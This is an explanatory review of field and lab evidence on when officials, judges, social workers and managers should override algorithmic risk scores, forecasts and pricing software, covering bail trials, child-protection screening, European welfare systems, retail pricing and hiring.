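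People can override a machine without disliking machines. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, de Véricourt says that people often attribute overrides to mistrust when the cause may be a lack of chances to learn. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if a doctor decides on her own judgement and only records what the machine would have recommended, she eventually learns whether the machine is better than she is. A hospital could do this for a trial period before letting the machine influence decisions, but if the machine is better, patients would miss out on its advice in the meantime.

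Most laboratory participants don't get a chance to learn, either. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases.

When the AI explained its output but participants got no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study assigned feedback at random, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the meta-analysis may underestimate reviewers who have had months to learn where a system fails.

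### Why good aids leave people below the aid

People who work with a highly reliable decision support system improve, but they tend to perform worse than the system does alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. It draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. Telling people how accurate the system is doesn't fully solve this problem.

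It offers three reasons: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they act as though the system is less accurate than the statistics show, and they trust human judgement more. The last reason fits badly with the Klingbeil experiment, in which only the advice labelled as AI swayed people. The wish to contribute seems more convincing, since an official who approves everything may reasonably wonder whether she is needed.

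Even a few unnecessary overrides are expensive when a system is very good. Suppose an aid is right 93% of the time and a person has no useful information of her own. If she always follows it, she is right 93% of the time too. If she reasons that it must be wrong in 7% of cases and reverses a random 7% of its outputs, she is right

$$0.93 \times 0.93 + 0.07 \times 0.07 \approx 87\%$$

of the time. She has overridden exactly as often as the system errs, and has nearly doubled the errors.

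People usually have some information of their own, but they combine it poorly with the aid's. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports three experiments with a 93%-reliable aid. People performed better with the aid than without it, but their scores were closest to those predicted by some of the least efficient ways of combining two judgements. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 participants, who fell furthest short of the best possible use of the aid when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance enough as the aid improved or the task got harder.

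This is consistent with the evidence on automation bias. A reviewer like the one in the first table can accept half of a system's errors and still reject too many of its correct outputs. As the system improves, it makes fewer errors for her to miss and produces more correct outputs for her to reject, so her mistaken rejections matter more.

An organisation could ask less of the official. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, detecting its errors, and outperforming both the person alone and the system alone. If the official decides only the cases that the software flags as beyond its competence, she has few chances to spoil a correct output, but she will also miss the errors that the software cannot detect. For example, a model that accepted the foot-and-mouth database's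 record of a farm in the North Sea would not have flagged it for review.

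## What did officials do with risk scores?

Courts and welfare agencies have used software on real cases for years, and a few have let researchers show its output to officials in some cases and hide it in others. The software usually produces a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is, for example, to miss a court date or suffer abuse. An official looks at the score and decides what to do.

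### Bail reforms that wore off

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and whether they must first deposit money (cash bail). In 2011 Kentucky made its judges consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Judges could still decide against the score.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found that risk scores considerably changed how judges set bail at first. But releases rose only slightly, and the judges returned to their old habits over the following years. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases. The effect wore off faster in a large Texas county, where releases without a money deposit rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5% after the county introduced risk assessment, but neither change lasted beyond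 two months.

Other courts have often departed from recommendations. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) summarises a report that found New York City judges don't follow their assessment's recommendations and are inconsistent across races.

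These judges kept their real authority. It is harder to say whether they were right to ignore the software, because a judge who went back to old habits may have noticed that the score added little to what she knew, or may just have found the old way easier.

### One score in two states

Dozens of American jurisdictions use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A local formula then turns the predictions into a recommendation.

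Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA before relying on it. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings. The court could release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or impose cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these hearings in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

| Share of hearings | Judge saw the PSA | Judge didn't see it |
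| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| Release, against a recommendation of cash bail | 17.1% | 20.7% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of release | 7.4% | 9.4% |

Most of the agreement in the first column would have happened anyway, since the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time even when the judge hadn't seen it.

To find out whether the PSA improved the decisions, the researchers needed to count mistakes, and half of the mistakes are invisible. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the court records show it. If she imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved perfectly well without it, nobody ever finds out. The random assignment gets around this. Counting both kinds of mistake, the judge's error rate is

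$$P(\text{bail}) + 2\,P(\text{released and offends}) - P(\text{would offend if released})$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 arrestees would offend if released. The judge imposes bail on 30 people, 12 of whom would have offended, and releases 70, of whom 8 offend. She has made 18 + 8 = 26 mistakes, which matches the formula's 30 + 16 − 20. A court can observe the first two terms but not the third, which is the number of arrestees who would offend if released. Because hearings were randomly assigned to have the PSA or not, the third term should be the same in both groups and cancel out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

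Ben-Michael and colleagues found no change in the error rate when the judge saw the PSA. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, for both missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also produced worse results. The data cover only one judge, a limitation that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out in an earlier analysis of the trial.

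*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, came to a similar conclusion in its summary. Among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court saw the PSA and 58% when it didn't, so the score changed decisions. But 28% of arrestees in the PSA group committed a new crime, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change either.

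Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk arrestees in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail changed few arrestees' behaviour. They estimate that about 5% of arrestees would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of who would offend could have improved very few outcomes.

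Judges in Dane County were usually more lenient than the PSA's recommendation, but judges in Utah were much harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Utah with 9,855 first arrests, in which judges worked from a written file without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges imposed cash bail in about 72% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 80% if they didn't. The study doesn't conclude that decisions made with the PSA were better or worse in general than those made without it. They look better the more weight one gives to the harm that cash bail does.

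A risk score that predicts what happens after release doesn't show how bail would change the outcome. Some defendants would stay out of trouble under any decision, and some would be rearrested under any decision. Bail would prevent a crime by a third group and provoke one by a fourth. The score puts defendants whom bail would stop in the same high-risk category as those who would be rearrested either way. Suppose one defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest with or without bail, and another has a 20% chance without bail and 5% with it. The score ranks the first defendant as the more urgent case, but bail reduces the risk only for the second. A judge who departs from the score might be making this distinction or might just be guessing.

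### Which judges should overrule the algorithm?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to distinguish judges who had useful knowledge from those who were guessing. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the US to introduce a pretrial risk assessment. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and judges often overrode its advice, either to release or to detain.

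Some judges are stricter than others, so to compare them fairly with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues asked what would have happened if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, but had chosen them by score. They used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how people detained by a strict judge would have behaved if released. This works because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people.

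On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges differed from the worse ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also read too much into an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In other ways the two groups were hard to tell apart. They had similar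 political affiliations and years of experience, though far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

The survey and the behavioural comparisons are only suggestive, but they support the idea that overrides are more useful when an official knows a fact the system lacks. They also show how hard it is to use such facts well, since every judge in the city had them and most used them badly.

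In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the recommendation, but the two comparisons measure different things. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed in the mid-Atlantic city, so the algorithm could only do better by picking different people to release. In Dane County, the recommendation called for cash bail in about 36% of hearings and the judge imposed it in about 25%, so some of the recommendation's extra mistakes may come from where the county set the threshold. The rest could be due to a weak score or an unusually good judge.

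### Two child protection trials that went well

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a county where a team of about five social workers discusses each report and decides within minutes whether to send an investigator. The team sends an investigator in about 30% of cases.

The researchers randomly gave teams access to a score for some of the 4,681 reports in their trial. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Teams could choose whether to use it, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams sent out no more investigators overall. Such admissions are rare,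 so the exact size of the effect probably depends on a small number of children. But the outcome comes from hospital records, so it is more convincing than a measure the agency's own decisions could influence.

Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see the scores, and an earlier version of the paper reported that they became less likely to be. The teams' results therefore didn't come from following the score. A manager who judged the tool by how often teams departed from the score would have concluded that it had failed.

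Grimon and Mills think that the score helped because it summarised the family's history. That left the team more time to consider the new allegation, which the algorithm didn't know about. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score talked more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. The gains were largest for complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure. The teams may also have been asking whether a visit would help, which the score doesn't predict. (A family can be at high risk and already have every service the county offers.)

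This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't vary the meeting format or the type of score, so we can't tell which features mattered. Group discussion may also have helped. Unlike the co-pilots in Skitka's flying experiment, who had other work to do, a social work team meets to discuss the case. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone. That estimate is less certain than the injury result because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided.

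In the other trial, officials did follow the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records and could decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, and little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the racial gaps didn't widen. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, because placing a child in foster care may reduce reports about the family for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the two trials are good evidence that a score can help officials who keep the decision, whether or not they do what it suggests.

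Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a similar score, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues, cited by Grimon and Mills, found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score the fault had distorted. They had other information about the family and evidently used it. Their decisions also showed much smaller racial and socioeconomic gaps than the algorithm alone would have produced.

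Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concluded from the earlier research that people can't reliably do what such policies require. Most bail judges fit his description well, but the child protection results show that it isn't true everywhere. The social workers had a separate source of information and, in Grimon and Mills's county, a routine for discussing it.

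### When officials almost never change the score

European police forces and welfare offices have reported far fewer overrides. Spain's VioGén predicts whether a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence, and the police use its risk level to decide how to protect her. Officers can change the level but have kept it in about 95% of cases. In 2024 the New York Times reported on an official review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. These figures don't show how many killings the system helped to prevent, and even a good scoring system will miss some deaths if it rates most women as low risk. But a second opinion would have been most useful in those 55 cases. Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

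In Catalonia, RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and prison staff use it when they advise on matters such as parole. They have disagreed with it in about 3.2% of cases. From 2014, Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles that were supposed to reflect how ready they were for work. The profile determined what help a person could get, and job centre staff could change it. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The group reported that staff lacked time to reconsider the profiles and feared trouble with their supervisors. Poland has since abolished the system. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so nobody can say whether the prisoners or unemployed people did better or worse than they would have without the software.

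### How to read an override rate

It is roughly right that the Utah judges didn't defer to the software, and probably right that the Polish staff did. But override rates alone can't establish either claim, since an official who agrees with a score may have reached the same answer without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* notes that when a judge agrees with the PSA, the data don't show what she would otherwise have done.

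What's missing is how often officials would disagree with the output if they couldn't see it. The Wisconsin and Utah trials supply that figure.

| Officials | Disagreed when they saw the output | Disagreed when they didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utah judges | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| Dane County judge | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| Spanish police | about 5% | unknown |
| Catalan prison staff | about 3.2% | unknown |
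| Polish job centre staff | 0.58% | unknown |

Dividing the drop in disagreement by its original level gives the share of disagreements that seeing the output removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{d_{\text{hidden}} - d_{\text{shown}}}{d_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Seeing the score removed about 19% of disagreements with the recommendation in Dane County and 10% in Utah. Both are net figures, since the score may have moved some decisions away from the recommendation, and the Dane County figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. For the Spanish police, the share depends on how often officers working alone would have disagreed with VioGén, which is unknown. If they would have disagreed in 6% of cases, seeing its output removed a sixth of their disagreements, less than in Dane County, but if they would have disagreed in 40%, it removed nearly nine-tenths.

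Spain could find out by asking officers, in a random sample of cases, to write down their own assessment before the software shows its risk level. This would take extra time, and officers might think harder than usual if they knew about the comparison, but the results would still be much more informative than the 95% figure.

Even a large share wouldn't prove that officials defer too much, because the output may be better than their own judgement. The fault in Allegheny County was useful because it showed whether screeners resisted bad output. Few agencies would deliberately show false scores for real children, but most could search their records for scores that turned out to rest on wrong data. They could also check how the overridden cases ended, as Angelova and colleagues did for the judges.

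A high override rate is no more reassuring by itself. The good and bad judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm equally often.

Incentives can also change how often officials follow recommendations, even when they have learned nothing new about the software. Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct barely changed. An audit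 of only the month before the election would have overstated how often these judges normally followed such recommendations.

### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

An average rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose officials act on 90% of fraud warnings about immigrants and 70% of equally reliable warnings about everyone else. If half of the warnings concern immigrants, the overall rate is 80%, and each decision on its own looks like ordinary discretion.

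*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three Dutch experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants were quite willing to reject an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, showing little sign of general automation bias. In the second experiment, however, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. They responded in much the same way to advice from a human expert.

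The third experiment, which used civil servants, didn't reproduce the result, although the result is often cited as a finding about them. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That's a reasonable guess, but the evidence for selective adherence among officials is still weaker than people often assume.

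Seeing a score can also reduce the effect of a stereotype on officials' decisions. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, teams without the score investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar underlying risk. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable rise in harm. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so this result needs confirming elsewhere.

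### Amsterdam's fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried to deal with discrimination in its Smart Check model before putting it to use. The model predicted which welfare applications needed investigation, and city staff would then investigate and decide. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than other applicants, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did no better than the city's own staff at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it. Measuring how often staff overrode the model would have been of little use, because staff who investigate only the flagged applications never see the ones the model missed.

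Green would make something like Amsterdam's test compulsory. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to publish evidence that it improves decisions and that officials can perform the oversight expected of them. Amsterdam's test was expensive and ended with nothing to deploy, which may discourage other cities from trying one, but it revealed the problem after only a few months of live use. Kentucky introduced its score statewide without a randomised trial, and Stevenson had to work out its effects from old court records.

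## What happened when managers could overrule a model?

Courts never find out how a detained defendant would have behaved after release, but a retailer can estimate what would have happened without managers' overrides. It can let managers overrule the software for some products or in some shops, follow the software in the rest, and compare profits. Researchers have done this at several companies. Overrides lost money in one experiment and made money in another, while at a third company some made money and others lost it.

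### Spare parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose software flagged products no longer worth stocking in particular shops. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the shops. In the rest, a merchant (the employee in charge of that product) could keep it on the shelf.

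The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products in the growth stage, when sales are still climbing, and lowered profits on mature and declining products. The average gain on a growth product was roughly three times the average loss on the others, but growth products were evidently too few to make up for the losses.

A likely reason is that the software relied on past sales. A part for a recent car model sells slowly until those cars are old enough to break down, and a merchant can anticipate the increase. For a part that has sold for fifteen years, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

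*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports a later experiment at a spare parts chain. This time, the merchants could change the sales forecast, which an algorithm then used to work out how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher with their adjustments than under full automation.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Nearly all of the gain came from a small share of the products. The table sorts the products by their gross margin in the previous year and gives the effect on profit in standard deviations.

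| Products, by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Effect of merchants' adjustments on profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top tenth | 62% | +0.50 |
| Second tenth | 21% | +0.23 |
| Third tenth | 8% | +0.07 |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 6% | no clear effect |
| Seventh tenth | 1.5% | −0.04 |
| Eighth tenth | 0.7% | −0.03 |
| Last two tenths | 0.5% | close to zero |

The top fifth of products accounts for 97% of the net gain, so the chain could have kept almost all of it, and saved the merchants most of the work, by limiting their changes to those products. The merchants didn't select products this way. Among established products, they changed the forecast for 82% of the high-margin ones and 79% of the low-margin ones.

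Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment improves a forecast. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let $\eta$ be the amount that the merchant adds or subtracts. Then

$$\text{variance of the final error} = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

The term $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the noise that adjusting brings in. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any constant bias, which was tiny here, the adjustments help only if

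$$\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$$

In the experiment $\sigma_\eta^2$ was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the merchants cut the variance by 1,768. The ratio of 2,065 to 2,361 is 0.87, which means that when a merchant raised a forecast by 10 units, the algorithm's forecast had been about 8.7 units too low on average. A 10-unit increase breaks even when the forecast was 5 units too low on average. A merchant who raises forecasts by 10 when they are really 4 too low has information that the algorithm lacks, but she makes the forecasts worse because she should have raised them by only 4.

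As in the first experiment, merchants were most useful on new products. Their adjustments cut the average squared error by about 60% for products in the growth stage but hardly changed it for established ones. Higher profit didn't always come with more accurate forecasts, however. Merchants added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, although they didn't measurably improve the forecasts for either. One possible reason is that some errors cost more than others. Too low a forecast for an expensive part can lose a sale, while too high a forecast may only leave the part on the shelf for another month.

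Neither experiment compared overrides of a model's inputs with overrides of its outputs, so the two together only suggest that managers should correct the inputs and leave the outputs alone. A merchant who hears that a large garage is about to open can add this to the forecast, and the algorithm still calculates how much stock it justifies. The evidence is also limited because the first experiment covered only products that the software had already flagged for removal, and merchants' overrides may do unusually badly on those.

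### Blocking the worst overrides

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default and managers step in where they think they can do better. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report two experiments in which the company blocked some of these changes. (Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.)

The managers' changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The managers follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is going out of fashion before the sales figures show it. But a manager always proposes the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate price for each. So an override can draw on the manager's knowledge of fashion but ignore differences in local demand.

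Zalando could already predict the difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. In the first experiment, with 32,000 products in 12 countries, it used these predictions to identify the overrides likely to do worst. Blocking those overrides for a treatment group raised profits significantly.

That result doesn't justify abolishing overrides altogether. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell, and profit didn't change significantly. Managers could only lower prices, so it isn't surprising that their overrides brought in revenue. The overrides with good predictions had increased profits. Blocking those with poor predictions again seemed to raise profits, but this time the effect could have been due to chance.

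Huelden and colleagues suggest blocking the overrides that an algorithm predicts are unpromising and keeping the rest. The predictions did reasonably well in experiments that scored the overrides by actual profits, which eases the concern that it is circular to let an algorithm decide when people may depart from it.

A filter like this would still tend to block valuable overrides by managers who have noticed that the model is wrong. If the software overestimates demand for a coat, it will probably also predict that discounting the coat is a mistake. The filter also moves some authority back to the software, because a manager can still propose any price, but her discounts take effect only when the software predicts that they will do well.

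### Old habits at Zara

In 2008, Zara ran a test in two countries of software that recommends clearance prices, and its clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. The company then extended the software to its other countries but let a manager for each country make the final decision. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter sales of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. The paper also cites an electronics company whose experts were overriding their stock software more than 80% of the time after a year.

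The managers' incentive pay was proportional to revenue, which the software maximised, so a difference in goals probably doesn't explain why they overruled it.

Before the software arrived, managers cut a price when they thought stock would probably be left after the sale, or when they wanted to merge two price categories and have fewer prices to set. Many kept doing this after it arrived. The software often recommended no change and the manager cut the price anyway. The median recommended cut was zero, and the median actual cut was about 20%.

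Suppose a shop has 100 dresses and would sell 80 at €20 or all 100 at €15. The higher price brings in €1,600 and the lower one €1,500. Everyone can see the 20 dresses left on the rail at the higher price, but the €100 lost by choosing the lower price doesn't show up anywhere. In the countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the model for each extra week the stock was likely to last.

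More work had opposite effects on the two groups. An extra price category made managers for Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers for Zara's own shops, who all worked at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves to their colleagues when the job got harder. The franchise managers may have been happier to leave the extra work to the software.

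Zara then changed the screen to draw attention to revenue. In 2011 it added a score that divides clearance revenue by the value of the original stock at full price, but this made no significant difference. In 2012 it showed each manager's score from the same week of the previous year next to the current one, and acceptance among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 points relative to the others. A score of 43 is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the previous year's 47.

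Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this wasn't a randomised trial. Franchise managers started with a lower acceptance rate and could have been catching up anyway, although each group's average had stayed about the same after the first change. The acceptance rate rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by 5 among the quarter who had accepted the most. Some of that pattern is probably chance, because people at either extreme tend to move back towards the average.

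Higher acceptance doesn't prove that prices got better. Revenue scores had also improved by the winter of 2013, but by then the managers had three more years of experience. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that accepting more recommendations was worthwhile. Even with the new screen, a manager learned only how the season was going overall. She couldn't tell whether a particular price cut had paid off, because she never saw what the dresses would have earned at the recommended price.

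### Hiring against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged their hiring managers to use the rating but let them hire any applicant.

Keeping workers is a constant problem in these jobs. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after spending the first few weeks in paid training. The companies introduced the test at different sites at different times, and workers hired using the test stayed about 25% longer.

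Once the test was in place, 445 managers made 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired only the lower-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies to get an exception rate. For example, if five greens and five yellows apply for three jobs and the manager hires two greens and a yellow, she has passed over three greens for that yellow, which makes three exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 15, so her exception rate is 3/15, or 20%. The average rate was 22%.

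Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures 6–7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer. Exceptions also seem to have removed much of the test's benefit. The test lengthened tenures by about a quarter at sites with an average exception rate, but by less than a tenth at sites with a rate one standard deviation higher.

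The study was observational, and Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who had received an offer. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires yellow applicants, she will appear to have preferred the yellow ones. These false exceptions could produce the same correlation, because workers may also quit sooner where good applicants have better options elsewhere. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where false exceptions should be less common.

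Managers passed over some applicants one month and hired them later. The greens among them stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is noisy. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This evidence is fairly persuasive because it compares the people a manager chose with people she could apparently have hired instead.

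The companies recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions were getting faster workers in exchange for earlier departures. Some exceptions may still have been right, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions could be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

These hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A manager who hires an applicant rated yellow, and never hears that he left after five weeks, has no reason to decide differently next time.

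### Private information and quick feedback

A good override seems to require information that the model lacks, unless the model has made a plain mistake, but having that information isn't enough. Huelden and colleagues cite a study of hotel prices by Garcia and others, in which managers who had private information, or thought they had, didn't necessarily set better prices than the software recommended. They also cite Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, who built a model of how a company's salespeople had priced in the past. In a field experiment, the model's recommendations raised profits. If a model that imitates the salespeople can improve on their pricing, some of the day-to-day variation in their prices is probably noise.

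The direction of an override may help show whether it was informed. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 demand forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially if the cut was large, while raising one was more likely to do harm. Perhaps planners make large cuts only for a definite reason, such as a cancelled order, but raise a forecast a little just because they are optimistic.

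The evidence for quick feedback is more indirect, since none of these studies gave some managers prompt results on their overrides and withheld them from others. The feedback managers ordinarily get can also mislead them. A merchant who keeps a flagged part sees every sale it makes, but not what another product would have earned in the same space. She could easily conclude that her overrides are doing well when they are losing money.

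A retailer could correct this by still following the software in a few randomly chosen shops when a merchant overrides it, then showing her the difference in results. She would then have the comparison that Kesavan and Kushwaha had. The company would lose whatever her good overrides would have earned in those shops, which is one reason to use only a few.

Another argument for allowing overrides is that people can catch extreme pricing errors, a benefit that average profits may not capture. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that tracked competitors until a textbook cost $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. An experiment during an ordinary season would probably include no such failure. People don't need private information to recognize these errors, but someone has to be checking the prices. Software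 can also prevent some of these failures. Zalando, for example, limits how far its algorithm can move a price in a week.

### Executives who asked ChatGPT

A retailer sets thousands of prices a week, so it can learn whether its managers or the model set better prices. Executives make strategic decisions much less often, and the software they consult may be a chatbot with no track record on those decisions.

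*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 executives and managers looked at recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and forecast the price a month ahead. Dataconomy reports that the researchers then divided them at random into two groups. One group discussed the question with other executives, while the other consulted ChatGPT and was told not to talk to anyone. They all then revised their forecasts.

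The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

The result about accuracy is weaker than it seems because everyone forecast the same share. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the same optimism would have looked like good judgement. When 150 people are wrong about one price for the same reason, their errors provide much less evidence than 150 independent forecasts would. The changes in optimism and confidence are better evidence because they don't depend on the later share price.

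ChatGPT may have passed its own biases on to the executives. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts of short-term returns extend past trends too strongly, although individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. Executives who picked up these biases would end up much like those in the experiment, but nobody has checked whether that happened.

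The experiment also had no group that thought again without help, so it can't show how much of either change came from reconsidering alone. No group asked ChatGPT first and then defended the answer to colleagues, which is probably closer to how a company would use it. Colleagues might have talked the executives out of their new optimism, or they might have become overconfident together, especially if they had all asked the same chatbot.

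## Is it safer to show consequences than to recommend an action?

In experiments, people cope better with a wrong description of consequences than with a wrong instruction, but the wrong description still does harm. A forecast leaves people more to decide than a recommendation does, so many designers hope that a system that only describes consequences will leave the official's judgement intact. But a forecast can mislead people too. ChatGPT made executives more optimistic about Nvidia's share price without telling any of them to buy.

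### Pilots in icing conditions

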